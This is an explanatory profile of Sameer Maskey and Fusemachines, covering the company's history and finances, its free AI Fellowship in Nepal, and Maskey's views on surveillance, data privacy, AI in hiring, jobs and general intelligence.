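# Sameer Maskey on Democratizing AI in Nepal and the Developing World

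## Who Sameer Maskey is and what he means by democratizing AI

Sameer Maskey is a Nepali-American computer scientist and entrepreneur. He founded Fusemachines, a New York company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems for other businesses and employs much of its engineering staff in Nepal, and he teaches AI at Columbia University as an adjunct associate professor. Maskey argues that people with the ability to do this work live everywhere but can learn it in only a few places, so poorer countries should train their own AI engineers. He calls this "democratizing AI". Fusemachines has run free training programmes based on this idea since 2017, and in 2026 Maskey extended it by proposing that Nepal build its own national AI computing centre.

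### From Kathmandu to IBM

Most accounts of Maskey's life rest on interviews with him, and they disagree on small details. He grew up in Thamel, a district of Kathmandu, and began preparing for a career in medicine, as his parents wanted. In *Nepal can undergo economic transformation through digital economy*, an interview by the editor of the Nepali newspaper Republica, Maskey recalled that he studied biology and passed the education ministry's scholarship examination for medical school. But a film about AI had made him consider a different career.

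Maskey had no computer at home, but an aunt let him use hers. According to *CEO Demonstrates the Power of Education*, a profile in the trade publication AIwire, he went through a printed guide to American colleges and listed the ones that gave full scholarships. Bates College, in Maine, offered him one, and he left for the United States in 1998. When Bates telephoned and pointed him to its website, he did not know that universities had websites.

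Bates had no computer science programme at the time, according to ICT Samachar's *From Thamel to Nasdaq*, so Maskey took his degree in mathematics and physics and looked for computing elsewhere. Rana (2019) describes that search in *Sameer Maskey*, an interview for the Kathmandu Post. In his first year, Maskey wrote to professors across the country asking to work for them, and was turned down until one in Alabama took him on for the summer. The next year his emails reached Alan W Black, a leading figure in speech synthesis. By the end of his third year, Maskey had built a system that read typed Nepali aloud and a small version of one that translated spoken Nepali into spoken English.

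ICT Samachar dates the talking system a little earlier, to around 2000, and AIwire describes it as speech recognition, which converts speech to text rather than text to speech. In Fusemachines' *Letter from the CEO's Desk* (2026), Maskey says he built the first Nepali speech synthesizer at Carnegie Mellon University. His version fits Rana's account best.

He completed his doctorate in computer science at Columbia in 2008 under Julia Hirschberg, according to Columbia University's December 2017 article *NYC company, with an assist from Columbia online teaching, is training AI*. By his own accounts, he then joined IBM's Watson Research Center, though ICT Samachar places his time at IBM before the doctorate. At IBM he worked on speech-to-speech translation, in which a machine translates speech in one language into speech in another. The languages included Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, Farsi and Pashto.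 He resigned in January 2013 to start a company, and he also taught at Columbia.

### Fusemachines

Maskey wrote the company's first product in his living room. It was a dialogue system, a precursor to today's chatbots, meant for telephone helplines where callers could wait 20 to 40 minutes for a person. New York City's government became the first client within the year. It was Michael Bloomberg's last year as mayor, and officials rushed the contract through because they wanted the system running before he left. Maskey told AIwire that this gave him a completely false idea of how hard selling is, and about three lean years followed.

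The company also had an early presence in Kathmandu. New Business Age's *Fusemachines Debuts on NASDAQ* traces it to 2011 and a small firm, Parakhi.com, with two rooms in the Anamnagar district. Maskey has described the early operation as two tables in a room of his sister's house in the same district. By late 2017 Fusemachines had 80 engineers, more than 85 percent of them in Nepal, and was selling chatbots and software that sorted sales leads. It now sells tools for tasks such as detecting fraud and extracting information from documents, mainly to retail and real estate companies.

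Much of this work depends on machine learning, which is also the main subject that Fusemachines teaches. In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules, such as marking an email as spam if it contains a certain phrase. In machine learning, the engineer supplies examples, and the software derives a rule from them. To sort sales leads, for example, an engineer would typically start with records of past leads that show which ones ended in a sale. The software uses a formula with many adjustable numbers to predict the outcome of each past lead, compares the prediction with what happened, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the engineer tests the formula on records it has not yet processed, because a formula can fit old cases perfectly and still fail on new ones. If it passes, it can score new leads. In *Episode 87* of the podcast Voices in AI, host Byron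 Reese summarized the method as finding patterns in data about the past and using them to predict the future. Maskey agreed and added that it takes a great deal of data.

Fusemachines has more than 400 staff worldwide, according to its *About us* page, and New Business Age reports that over half are of Nepali origin. To go public, the company agreed in 2024 to merge with CSLM Acquisition Corp, a Nasdaq-listed shell company that existed to merge with a private business. The deal valued Fusemachines at $200 million, and CSLM's affiliates committed up to $19.44 million in new money. Trading began on 23 October 2025. New Business Age called Fusemachines the first company with a founder of Nepali origin to join the exchange, and the governor of Nepal's central bank, passing through New York, congratulated Maskey in Times Square.

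Fusemachines' revenue fell from roughly $9 million in 2024 to $7.71 million in 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Fusemachines Inc*, a page that compiles the company's filings. The net loss shrank from $15.4 million to $928,000, according to *Note 15. Net loss per share* in the company's annual report. The day-to-day business was still far from breaking even. Gross profit was about $4 million and selling and administrative costs were some $9 million, so gains from outside that business must have covered most of the gap. Operations used $5.53 million in cash. At the end of the year the company had $7.54 million in assets and shareholders' equity of minus $14.58 million, which means that claims on the company far exceeded what it owned. Maskey told shareholders in April 2026 that Fusemachines had finished the year with no debt. This can be true, since liabilities include more than loans, but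 it is a flattering way to describe that balance sheet.

Fusemachines' market value has fallen steeply. On 27 March 2026 Nasdaq notified the company that its listed securities had been worth less than the required $50 million for 30 business days. Nasdaq sent another warning on 24 July because the company's publicly held shares were worth less than a separate $15 million minimum. edgar.tools' *Fusemachines receives Nasdaq notice of minimum market-value deficiency* gives the deadline for recovery as 20 January 2027. In August the company issued a $2.5 million note, a form of debt, and a warrant, which is a right to buy shares, to affiliates of the investment firm Meteora. The Boardroom Alpha page that carries Fusemachines' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) on that deal shows a market value of about $23 million, less than an eighth of the company's value in the merger.

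Fusemachines' finances matter to its fellows as well as its shareholders, because the company trains them for free. UKaid, the British government's aid programme, has supported some of its teaching in Nepal, but the free training also depends on Fusemachines, which spends more cash than it takes in.

### The argument

Maskey starts from the idea that "talent is everywhere, but opportunity is not," a line he has repeated for years, most recently in his *Letter from the CEO's Desk* (2025). He draws it partly from his own life. He told AIwire that he was one of the lucky ones, and that many children in Nepal were better than he was but never got a scholarship.

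The line could mean that ability is spread evenly across the world or, more weakly, that every country has many more able people than it trains. Maskey's evidence supports only the weaker claim. He points to the Nepali engineers on his staff and to the students in his courses, whom Fusemachines picks from large numbers of applicants. Choosing a few excellent people from a large group shows that the group contains some, but not that they are as common there as anywhere else. The practical case for training doesn't depend on ability being evenly spread. If Nepal has several thousand people who could do this work and a few hundred who have learned how, there is plenty to gain from teaching the rest.

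Maskey thinks engineers in developing countries, and in poorer parts of the United States, lack good teaching. He told Voices in AI that they could be "equally good" with the right content and professors. As evidence, he compares students in two places. When Fusemachines offered Columbia's online AI courses free in Nepal, he found the students as good as the ones he taught in New York. His opinion carries some weight because he has taught in both places, but it is one teacher's judgement of his own programme, without test scores to support it.

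The gap also begins well before anyone reaches an AI course. When Rana asked whether Nepali students were prepared for such advanced material, Maskey answered that most were not ready to take the first class. He thinks they first need to learn mathematics for solving problems, not for passing examinations. He told Voices in AI that plenty of engineers can watch a few videos, pick up ready-made tools and build a simple application without knowing how the algorithms work, and he does not think they can build really good systems. If he is right, a six-month course can help people who already have the mathematics, but the much larger number who don't will need better schools.

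Maskey expects the training to bring people several benefits, most obviously money. Columbia University reported that trained Nepali engineers earn higher salaries, which often support a whole family.

He also expects them to work on problems that no foreign company would bother with. He thinks Nepal has to produce its own engineers because it could never afford those from the United States or Europe. His favourite example is a drone that carries medicine to hill villages where delivery overland can take two days. One of the trainees proposed it, and Maskey approved it although it was not part of the business plan. He has also suggested drones that find the failing parts of a farm, drought forecasts based on government data, and software that gives doctors a ranked list of five possible diseases when they consult with remote patients by video or telephone. Rana notes that the National Innovation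 Centre, led by the Nepali inventor Mahabir Pun, was already delivering medicine by drone and running remote consultations. Nepalis were solving these problems without Maskey's courses, which is good evidence for his view of local talent but weaker evidence that his training is what brings it out.

The largest benefit Maskey hopes for is to Nepal as a whole. He told Republica that with AI education in every corner of the country, Nepal could become known for its AI talent and turn into a hub for the field, and its whole economy could change. This is the least certain part of his argument, because skilled people can leave, as Maskey himself did, and a country that trains engineers without having employers for them may be training them for someone else. He recognizes at least part of this problem, saying in the same interview that the transformation would take a large number of AI companies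 and that Fusemachines' contribution is not enough.

### Education, jobs and technology

Maskey uses "democratizing AI" to mean giving people access to AI technology, education and jobs, rather than a say in how companies build AI or how governments regulate it. Columbia University defines the term as making AI available to people and companies that do not have it. In the Voices in AI interview, Maskey spoke of democratizing AI by teaching talented engineers from communities that others overlook. Fusemachines' biography of him adds jobs, and the company has also said he thinks that teaching AI and bringing AI technology into a poor community will together create AI jobs there.

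The education part is the easiest to recognise as a public good, because Fusemachines gives much of it away. Jobs are harder to judge, since the company is itself one of the employers. The technology part is hard to distinguish from ordinary business. Fusemachines' clients have included Time and H&M, and Maskey referred to "blue chip enterprise clients" in his 2025 letter to investors. A fraud detector may help such firms a good deal, but "underserved" does not usually describe companies like these.

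Maskey also applies the idea to the United States. On 13 April 2021 Forbes published his article *We Need to Teach AI in Rural America*. Fusemachines, which links to the article from its website, summarised it as a call to teach AI there and use potential that the country now wastes. In *This is how we can use AI to empower rural America*, he writes that knowledge of AI sits largely in cities while rural wages fall further behind, and that he knew the same digital divide as a boy in Kathmandu. He asks for training that people can follow from home, courses and teaching tools simple enough to work where schools are weak, workshops led by people from industry, and new businesses that build on whatever a district already does, such as farming. His 2025 letter extends the idea to inner cities.

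The American case extends the argument beyond poor countries. A farming county in the United States is much richer than Nepal, so if able people in both places go untaught, national poverty cannot be the whole explanation. Distance from good teachers would explain both cases.

### What the company gains

Fusemachines has always trained students partly for its own benefit, and Maskey has been open about this. He told Rana that he wanted to train a massive number of students "so that there is a talent pool for our own company" as well as for Nepal. The 2017 Columbia article describes the commercial motive more bluntly. AI engineers were scarce and the big technology firms could outbid any start-up for them, so Fusemachines trained its own in places where nobody else was looking. It paid them at or above the going rate in Kathmandu, about a third of the rate in New York. The first fellows took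 Columbia's online courses, so the university had an interest in presenting the programme favourably. That interest makes the article's praise for the programme a little less believable and its account of the commercial motive more believable.

A mixed motive does not make the argument wrong, since a company that needs engineers has a good reason to teach them properly, and to keep teaching when a donor might have lost interest. But what suits Fusemachines does not always suit Nepal. Columbia University reported in 2017 that the company had kept all its engineers, and offered this as perhaps the best evidence that the strategy was working. Keeping them all is a success for an employer, but a country that hopes its trained people will start firms and spread what they know would benefit if some of them left the company. If Maskey's larger hope came true and many AI companies competed for staff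 in Kathmandu, wages there would rise and Fusemachines would lose part of the cost advantage on which it grew.

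## The AI Fellowship and the courses for a wider public

In Fusemachines' early years, Maskey trained its engineers himself, in Kathmandu or over Skype. This sometimes took 80 percent of his time, and he often got up before dawn in New York to reach his students. The engineers he had taught then began to teach new ones, but Columbia University reported that the company still could not train people as fast as it needed them. In January 2017 it started the AI Fellowship, a free and selective course in machine learning. Two programmes for a wider public followed. AI Shikshya for Nepal brings AI teaching into schools and colleges, and AI2GO is a short paid course for people with no technical background.

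### How the fellowship works

Applicants take an exam and then have interviews. For the first round, Fusemachines offered 25 places in Kathmandu, received more than 400 applications and took 27 people. Fourteen of them already worked for other companies, including some direct competitors. In *AI Entrepreneur* (2018), an interview with the Nepali business magazine B360, Maskey recalled that this left the company "in a fix", because it had promised to choose purely on merit and would now be paying to train other companies' staff. The company trained them anyway. Fellows pay nothing and do not have to work for Fusemachines.

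The first fellows took Columbia's online MicroMasters in AI, a year-long set of four graduate-level courses in artificial intelligence, machine learning, robotics and computer animation. The courses equaled a quarter of the coursework for a master's degree in computer science. Fusemachines' engineers and scientists mentored the fellows. Halfway through, nobody had dropped out, though some fellows with jobs were struggling to keep up.

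Keeping everyone that long is rare in online education. Maskey told Voices in AI that people sign up for online courses and forget about them after four weeks. So he brought fellows into an office or classroom once or twice a week to work on assignments and projects together and get some teaching. He thought this had greatly improved completion, but he gave no rate. The course has since moved mostly online. Fusemachines (2022) called that year's fellowship an "online live certification program", and according to Fusemachines (2026), the 2026 course combines weekly live lectures and self-paced study with some in-person exercises. Live lectures may hold people better than recorded ones. Still, the company seems to have cut back the in-person meetings that Maskey believed kept students from quitting, and without completion rates outsiders can't tell whether more students now quit.

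Fusemachines also replaced Columbia's courses with its own. According to *AI Fellowship Program Nepal*, Shikhrakar's page about his teaching, fellows begin with mathematics and computer science, then study machine learning and deep learning, which uses many-layered networks of adjustable numbers. They then specialise in either images or language and finish with a real project under a mentor. The 2026 version adds generative AI, writing instructions for AI models, and keeping models running reliably once customers depend on them. The new curriculum suits the company's business better than robotics and animation did, but fellows lost a credential from a famous university. Fusemachines' school has no accreditation and gives no degrees, according to Study International's *AI skills gap*. The course also shrank from a year in 2022 to six months by 2024.

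### How far it has grown

In 2022, Fusemachines offered 100 AI Fellowship places in Nepal with support from UKaid, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Fusemachines announces AI Fellowship 2022 in Nepal*. In 2024, PYMNTS's *From Kathmandu to AI Frontiers* put the total at over 800 fellows across 12 countries. A November 2025 article in New Business Age gave the total as both "over 1,000" and "over 800", and by February 2026 Fusemachines counted more than 1,200.

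In April 2026 Fusemachines gave investors a more modest figure. It wrote in its *Registration Statement (Form S-1)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, that it had certified "hundreds" of fellows across the United States, Nepal and the Dominican Republic. The figures may differ because a person can take a course without earning the certificate, in which case a good many fellows never finished. The company may also have copied the sentence from an older document. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so "hundreds" is the safer figure.

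Even 1,200 is far below what Maskey hoped for. In 2017 he expected to place 2,000 engineers within three to five years. Around 2020 he told Study International that he wanted to train 10,000 in five years through partner colleges and franchise schools. Fusemachines also planned a classroom centre in every province of Nepal, starting with Kathmandu.

The costs help to explain why a free programme could not reach 10,000 fellows. In 2018 Maskey put the full cost of a 25-person cohort at $40,000 to $50,000, or $1,600 to $2,000 per fellow. At that rate 10,000 fellows would cost $16 million to $20 million, more than twice Fusemachines' revenue in 2025. Teaching mostly online should be cheaper per head, but engineers' time for mentoring and marking still costs money. The fellowship has remained a way to find and train a small number of very able people.

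### Courses for everyone else

Maskey admitted to Rana in 2019 that most Nepali students were not ready for the first class, so the exam keeps out most of the people he says he wants to help. He told B360 that a good machine learning engineer needs linear algebra, calculus, probability and statistics, and that many excellent programmers are weaker at machine learning than they should be because they lack this mathematics.

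Maskey's distinction between mathematics for solving problems and mathematics for passing exams matters here. A student can memorise the rules of calculus and get full marks for differentiating a function. To train a model, they also have to understand that the model's error is a function of its adjustable numbers, and that the derivative shows which way to change each number to reduce the error. A student who has only practised the rules will struggle from the first week, even if they work hard.

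Through AI Shikshya, which began in 2019, colleges such as Herald and Patan offer their students AI classes with textbooks and instructors from Fusemachines. In ICT Frame's *Why is it Important for Everyone to Learn AI Technology?* (2021), which uses the programme's English name, Maskey said that hundreds of students were learning AI through it. That made it no larger than the fellowship, and far short of the "massive number" he had hoped to train. College AI classes also come too late to fix weak school mathematics.

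AI2GO was for people who would never build a model. In *Democratizing AI by Empowering Nepalese Professionals Through Impactful AI Training*, a 2021 Fusemachines essay, Maskey described it as a four-week workshop with live online sessions, guest lectures from American professors and scientists, and some practical programming. It cost Rs 7,000, then about $60. The Nepali instructors could teach in Nepali or English. Maskey wanted a bank employee to understand what automating a loan application would take, and a hotel owner to see how software could predict demand and set room prices by season. The course also covered how AI might affect jobs and privacy.

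Fusemachines therefore gave its most expensive course free to people it might hire, and charged people it had no plans to hire for a basic one. That makes sense for a company, which can recover the cost of training an engineer it hires but not the cost of teaching a bank clerk about AI. But it is an odd arrangement for a programme meant to widen access, and it shows why the broadest AI education probably needs public money.

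The idea behind AI2GO is now dated. In 2021 Maskey said that AI was not yet in use in Nepal, apart from features built into foreign phones and other devices. By October 2026, The Kathmandu Post's *From induction cookers to bank records, Nepalis find ways to use AI* (2026) was describing a municipal official who used ChatGPT for household and office tasks, a ride-hailing driver who made social media videos with AI, and a bank employee who had cut hours off data checks. These three examples show that a clerk can now get useful work out of AI without first learning how machine learning works, though they don't show how common such use is. A course for the same audience today would need to spend more time on when to distrust an answer and what customer data to keep out of a chatbot. AI2GO's sessions on privacy and employment have probably stayed more relevant than its programming lessons.

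### Were the fellows as good as Columbia's students?

When Maskey judged his Nepali students as good as those he taught in New York, he was comparing one highly selected group with another. Fewer than seven in 100 applicants got in in the first round. He later told Republica that thousands applied for 25 to 30 places, an acceptance rate of perhaps one in 100. A group chosen that strictly would probably do well in almost any country.

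Better evidence should exist, because the first fellows took the same online courses as people all over the world and somebody could have compared their marks. Fusemachines' engineers and fellows also entered two public contests, MS COCO and SQuAD. In MS COCO, software describes photographs, and in SQuAD it answers questions about a passage of text. Columbia University named Microsoft and MIT among their rivals but did not report the fellows' results.

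Nobody outside the company appears to have evaluated the fellowship, and no systematic record of fellows' later jobs or pay seems to be public. There are only a few general accounts. According to a 2024 merger filing, available through CapEdge, many of the 800-plus fellows live in Nepal and work for Fusemachines. Shikhrakar writes that many went to Fusemachines or other technology companies, or to study abroad. Maskey has mentioned alumni at IBM and Apple. These accounts show that some fellows did very well, but not how many did, or whether people who can pass such a hard exam would have found good jobs anyway.

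Fusemachines could answer that last question with records it probably has. Applicants who barely passed the entrance exam must be nearly the same, on average, as those who barely failed. If the company compared the two groups' jobs and salaries two or three years later, the course would account for most of the difference. The cohorts are small, so it would have to pool several years, but with thousands of applicants there should be plenty who barely failed.

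UKaid's involvement is another reason to want such figures. According to *Skills for Employment Programme Implementation*, a page from Britain's foreign ministry, the programme aimed to help at least 100,000 "poor and disadvantaged" young Nepalis into work or better jobs. Fellows are unlikely to be typical of that group. Fusemachines selects for mathematics and programming, and Maskey told B360 that it also looks for some English because all the teaching is in English. He described the trainees as underprivileged, but these criteria favour people who went to good schools. The company has since stopped requiring a degree, which should let in some self-taught applicants.

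### Cheap labour and emigration

Maskey told B360 that the fellowship had become "a sort of sourcing place" for Fusemachines. The company hired the students who were close to graduating, about half of each cohort. Roughly half of these engineers worked on its own products, and it supplied the others to clients that wanted AI staff. At the costs he gave, the company spent $3,200 to $4,000 to find and train each engineer, whom it then paid about a third of the New York rate. A critic could reasonably describe the fellowship as an inexpensive way to recruit low-paid engineers.

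The evidence here does not support the charge that Fusemachines exploited its fellows. The company's defence that it paid the going rate in Kathmandu or more is weaker than it sounds, because an employer with few rivals can strongly influence that rate. The fellows' freedom to leave is a better defence. Fusemachines knowingly trained its competitors' staff, and its alumni have gone to much larger firms. Most fellows would otherwise have had a job in Kathmandu without the training, so they were better off with the fellowship.

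A more serious problem is that most of the work has been for customers abroad. In 2018 Maskey said Fusemachines had never done business with a Nepali company, because local contracts were small and he had heard that clients paid late. The company was then about to take on its first Nepali client. Its projects for Nepal, such as software to read Nepali bank forms and the medicine drone that began as a fellow's idea, were still research. The engineers' salaries benefited Nepal by staying in the country, but Nepali firms and public services got much less from the engineers' skills than American ones did.

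Fellows are also free to leave Nepal. An early article in TechLekh, a Nepali technology site, described engineers going abroad to take part in the AI boom. Maskey's main answer is that people should be able to train and work without emigrating. In Fusemachines' *Building the Next Generation of AI Talent in Nepal* (2022), he presented the fellowship as first-class training that people could get without leaving the country, and noted that some fellows had gone on to large global companies. He also told ICT Frame that if Nepal became known for its AI engineers, foreign companies would come to hire them there.

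Remote work makes this plausible, and Fusemachines is an example, with some 300 people in Nepal by early 2024. The company's perfect retention record is weak evidence because it dates from the fellowship's first year, before the first group had finished. There is no later figure, and no count of how many fellows have emigrated. Not every departure is a loss, since Maskey himself left on a scholarship and came back with a company that employs hundreds of Nepalis. But few emigrants will do anything on that scale, and a training programme cannot plan on it.

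### Is there still work for junior engineers?

In 2019 Maskey told Voices in AI that the shortage of AI engineers would last at least several more years. AI now writes much of the routine code that employers used to give new graduates, so a course that once led almost directly to a job may no longer do so.

Fusemachines still tells investors that there is a growing shortage of skilled AI professionals. In its April 2026 filing, it cites a figure that 63 percent of businesses see AI and machine learning as their biggest skills gap. The same passage includes a forecast of AI software revenue "by 2025", a year that had already ended, so the company was evidently using old market research. Even a current survey of this kind would be weak evidence of demand for beginners, because a firm that badly needs someone experienced enough to run an AI project may have no use for a graduate who needs supervision.

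Fusemachines earns most of its income from professional services, and it bills most contracts by the time its staff spend on them. If AI lets an engineer finish in two days what used to take five, the company must find more work, charge more per day or employ fewer people. Maskey told Republica in early 2024 that the workforce was about to reach 500, and by late 2025 New Business Age put it at over 400. Revenue fell over roughly the same period. Losing a customer or two could explain all of this, since two clients brought in about 30 percent of revenue in 2025, and nothing in the filing ties the decline to AI. Still, the company does not seem to need many more junior staff.

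The fellowship's promises to applicants may also have become more cautious. TechLekh (2024) reported that fellows would get job placement opportunities. The Fusemachines announcement for 2026 offers "job-ready" skills but does not mention placement.

AI can now do much of the work of the tutorial-trained engineers Maskey worried about, which seems to strengthen his old case for teaching fundamentals. Someone who understands why a model fails on new data can check and correct the AI's work, so the mathematical part of the fellowship is probably worth more than it was in 2017. Kathmandu's low wages may now be less of an advantage. A New York client saves a lot by hiring a Nepali engineer instead of an American, but much less if the alternative is a coding agent that costs a few dollars an hour. New fellows may do better serving customers in Nepal, where the same tools could let a small team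 build software for hospitals or farms at a price those customers can afford.

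## His views on misuse, privacy, jobs and general intelligence

If more people learn to build AI, more people will also be able to misuse it. Maskey spoke about misuse in two interviews in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. He feared what people would do with AI, above all mass surveillance, much more than he feared machines turning on humanity. He has since commented on personal data, jobs and hiring, and some of his predictions are now old enough to compare with events.

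### Surveillance and armed drones

On Voices in AI, Byron Reese argued that people used to have privacy mainly because there were too many of them to watch, and that AI removes that limit. Software can transcribe every phone call and recognise every face, and the methods that find tumours can also find disloyal citizens. Maskey called this "a real issue". He worried about systems that follow people wherever they go and record whatever they do online. He also feared small armed drones with facial recognition, which he had seen in a video made to show what was possible. He was less worried, for the time being, about "Terminators" on the streets of New York.

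He was firmer that December, telling Rana that he did not share the fear behind Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's dire warnings about AI. He called facial recognition "the biggest surveillance tool" and said the frightening prospect was AI as a means of suppression, "not machines waking up and enslaving humanity".

These priorities made sense in 2019. Cameras and facial recognition already worked, so a government that wanted to track its critics needed money and staff but no scientific breakthrough. Still, Maskey's contrast leaves out the unintended harm that machines can do without "waking up." A machine can pursue a badly chosen goal without being conscious.

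### The medicine drone

Fusemachines' medicine drone was meant to use facial recognition, the technology Maskey fears most. He told Voices in AI that the company had built the drone the year before, with a facial recognition system, to fly to the front of a house and drop the medicine. But in December 2019 Rana described the project as still in testing and said Maskey planned to use facial recognition to reach the right person. The company probably had a flying prototype but had not finished the facial recognition. Neither interview mentions a delivery to a patient.

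Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a long list of numbers. Engineers train it to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and different lists for pictures of different people. To identify someone, the software compares the new list with stored ones and reports a match if two are close enough. The medicine drone needs only the patient's face on file, while a surveillance system compares every passer-by with thousands or millions of stored faces.

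That difference affects accuracy as well as privacy. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons. A drone looking for one patient would almost never give the medicine to the wrong person. A street camera that checked each face against a list of 100,000 people would produce about ten false matches for each passerby.

But the same software can do both jobs. Loading a longer list of faces turns the medicine drone into a surveillance drone, and replacing the medicine with explosives turns it into the weapon Maskey described. Safeguards therefore have to come from the rest of the design and from rules about who may use the drone. The patient could agree in advance to the use of their photograph. The drone could carry only that photograph, delete it after the delivery and keep no pictures of the neighbours, and someone outside the company could check that it did.

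Fusemachines could also leave out facial recognition. A clinic could give the patient a code to enter, or send the parcel to a local health worker who knows everyone in the village. Either might work better, since facial recognition requires the patient to come to the door, while a patient too ill to do so could give a relative the code.

Maskey named no safeguards in either interview, though neither interviewer asked him for any. He distinguished good uses from bad ones by their purpose, telling Voices in AI that drone technology could deliver medicine "if it's not used to do mass surveillance". Good intentions are a weak protection, because the people who build a drone may not be the ones who later decide how to use it.

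### Who should control personal data?

Maskey came closer to naming safeguards in 2021, when ICT Frame asked him about data security. He said that data is a person's property and that people have a legitimate interest in which company uses theirs. He wanted companies to set internal rules for using data ethically and take responsibility for how they collect it, and the government to prepare policies and laws. He has since called for regulation of AI itself, and he argues for a national computing centre partly to keep Nepali data under Nepali control.

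The first of these principles would at least require the patient's consent in the case of the drone. But property is an awkward model for personal data, because people can sell their property, and a villager who needs medicine is in no position to bargain over a photograph. And if facial data leaks, the person can't replace it as they could a bank card number.

Company rules also have a weakness, because a company that needs data will be tempted to write itself generous ones. In the same interview, Maskey said that collecting large amounts of data was necessary and important because AI cannot work without it. Laws can correct for that temptation, but they work better against companies than against the state that passes them. Maskey's greatest fear was suppression, which mostly comes from governments. Protecting people from it would also take courts or a regulator that could refuse a ministry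 access to the data.

He also urged Nepal to digitise its public services, since AI cannot use records that exist only on paper. Rana had described Nepali offices where officials still leafed through dusty registers. Getting a document this way is miserable, but paper records also make it very hard to search the whole population for critics of the government. Reese's point about privacy applies to these records as much as to phone calls. Digitising them could give Nepalis much better services but would remove this unintended protection, so the privacy law needs to come first.

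### AI in hiring

Fusemachines has since built one such safeguard, in software for recruiters. Maskey was very optimistic about AI in hiring early on. In August 2018 he told Sijapati, in *Meet the CEO on a mission to democratize Artificial Intelligence*, that recruiters could combine several sources of data to get a fuller picture of each candidate. "Human bias will be minimised," he said, and the employer could select the right person.

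Hiring software often learns from past hiring decisions as if they were correct. If a company's recruiters rarely chose graduates of women's colleges, the software will mark those graduates down to match the earlier decisions. MIT's Sloan business school reports that some AI tools have marked down graduates of women's colleges and historically Black colleges. Others penalised gaps in employment, which hurt parents who had stopped work to care for children. A widely sold program can repeat the same prejudice at hundreds of firms, far more than the one employer a prejudiced recruiter works for.

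Maskey's later articles for Built In, an American technology site, were more cautious. The site's summary of one says that a mix of "the best of humans and machines" makes hiring fair and efficient. Another recommends training staff and paying attention to data quality. Fusemachines lists a December 2023 Built In article titled *Here's What AI Does Best in the Hiring Process*, which also suggests that he now saw some parts of hiring as better left to people. Data quality has to mean more than accuracy, though, because software trained on accurate records of unfair decisions will still make unfair ones.

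The company now sells such tools. Its Interview Agent joins live video interviews, suggests technical questions and rates the answers as the candidate gives them, according to a company announcement carried by Quiver Quantitative, an investment data site. Fusemachines uses it in all its own technical interviews. In the announcement, Maskey said that it preserves "human judgment, accountability, and fairness". In July 2026 the company announced further agents that analyse résumés and point out inconsistencies in applications. IT Business Net's *Fusemachines Announces Agentic AI Suite for Talent Acquisition* (2026), a reprint of the press release, quotes Maskey saying the agents should strengthen recruiters' judgement, "not replace it".

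In October the company added a consent step, described in another press release, IT Business Net's *Fusemachines Rolls Out Compliance Features in HireFoundry.ai* (2026). Candidates first see a page that explains what the agent does and asks for their consent. If they decline, the recruiter interviews them without the agent, which does not listen, transcribe or analyse. This is much better than a promise to use data ethically, because a refusal switches the agent off. The company added the step largely for legal reasons, since American states have been passing different rules on AI in hiring.

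Consent does less to ensure fairness. Someone who badly needs the job may agree because they fear that refusing will look bad. The release describes consent to the Interview Agent, but not to the software that analyses résumés, which can affect a candidate's chances before any interview. Recruiters still make the decisions, but they may find it hard to ignore a low rating they have just seen. Fusemachines could publish how often recruiters overrule the ratings, which would show how much they still use their own judgement, and whether equally qualified men and women receive similar ratings. Neither press release gives any such results.

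### Jobs and the loan officer

Maskey also expected AI to help workers more than replace them. In 2021 ICT Frame asked him about the argument that bank staff would lose their jobs when banks automated lending. He answered that AI would take another 10 to 20 years to replace jobs, and that automation was also creating new ones. With AI's help, he said, a loan officer could process 30 applications instead of 20.

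The example is less reassuring than it sounds, because AI that only helps officers can still reduce the number a bank needs. Suppose a bank receives 600 applications a week and each officer handles 20, so it needs 30 officers. If AI lets each officer handle 30 and the number of applications stays the same, the bank needs only 20 officers, a third fewer. Applications would have to rise by half, to 900, to keep all 30 officers busy. If they rose by a fifth, to 720, the bank would need 24.

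The number of loans might well rise in Nepal. Faster processing could make small loans worthwhile for banks and bring in farmers and shopkeepers who now borrow from relatives or moneylenders. Banks might also let their loan officers spend longer on difficult cases. Whether AI replaces loan officers therefore depends at least as much on the demand for loans as on how well the software works, and Maskey's distinction between helping workers and replacing them isn't enough to answer the question.

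His forecast runs to between 2031 and 2041, so it is too early to call it wrong. The same arithmetic applies to call centres, where Fusemachines began. In a December 2025 interview, which the company filed as its *Form 8-K* (2025), Maskey recalled asking whether machines could answer customers' calls "instead of humans", or at least assist the staff. Even machines that only assisted staff would reduce the number of jobs if they shortened the average call and customers rang no more often than before.

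Maskey has given a good reason why completely replacing workers takes time. In the December 2025 interview, he described an AI agent that handles refunds and gets 10 percent of them wrong. He said that is "a no go" for a company with millions of customers. A million refund requests would produce 100,000 mistakes. A firm can use such a system much sooner if employees check its work, but it is unclear how many employees the checking would require.

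His tone has changed since 2019, when he told Rana that AI's effects would be "slow and steady" and nothing like the launch of the iPhone. In April 2026 he told shareholders that AI "increasingly takes action" on people's behalf and called this a "fundamental transformation" in how they will work, according to The Manila Times' *Fusemachines CEO Sameer Maskey Highlights Agentic AI Opportunity and Growth Strategy* (2026). Later that year Fusemachines announced an "AI Twin", a digital employee that can attend meetings, according to Disrupts' *Fusemachines unveils AI Twin to put digital staff in meetings*. Such a product is harder to describe as only helping human employees. But Maskey gave no new date for the replacement of jobs, and as a chief executive writing to shareholders, he had reason to make his market sound large.

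### Would existing methods reach general intelligence?

In 2019 Maskey thought the methods then in use would probably not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. He explained on Voices in AI that machine learning needed enormous amounts of data, while his four-and-a-half-year-old could pick up a couple of words and start making conversation. Nobody knew how to build a machine that could generalise from so little. Researchers were feeding more data into bigger systems, which he regarded as an old approach that only simulated intelligence. He expected AGI to need a fundamentally new idea.

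Maskey did not rule out AGI. He reasoned that neurons signal one another by switching on and off, so perhaps mathematics could reproduce what they do. Reese objected that researchers had spent 20 years trying to model a worm with only 302 neurons. He also said his guests were split almost evenly on whether existing methods would be enough, so Maskey's doubts were common at the time.

In both interviews, he used the ability to read and discuss a book as a test of machine intelligence. He said on the podcast that this would require AGI and was still far off. He told Rana that no machine could read a philosophy book "and have a discussion with you".

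Any leading chatbot can now do this. AI also writes large programs and proves new mathematical theorems, which Maskey did not ask for.

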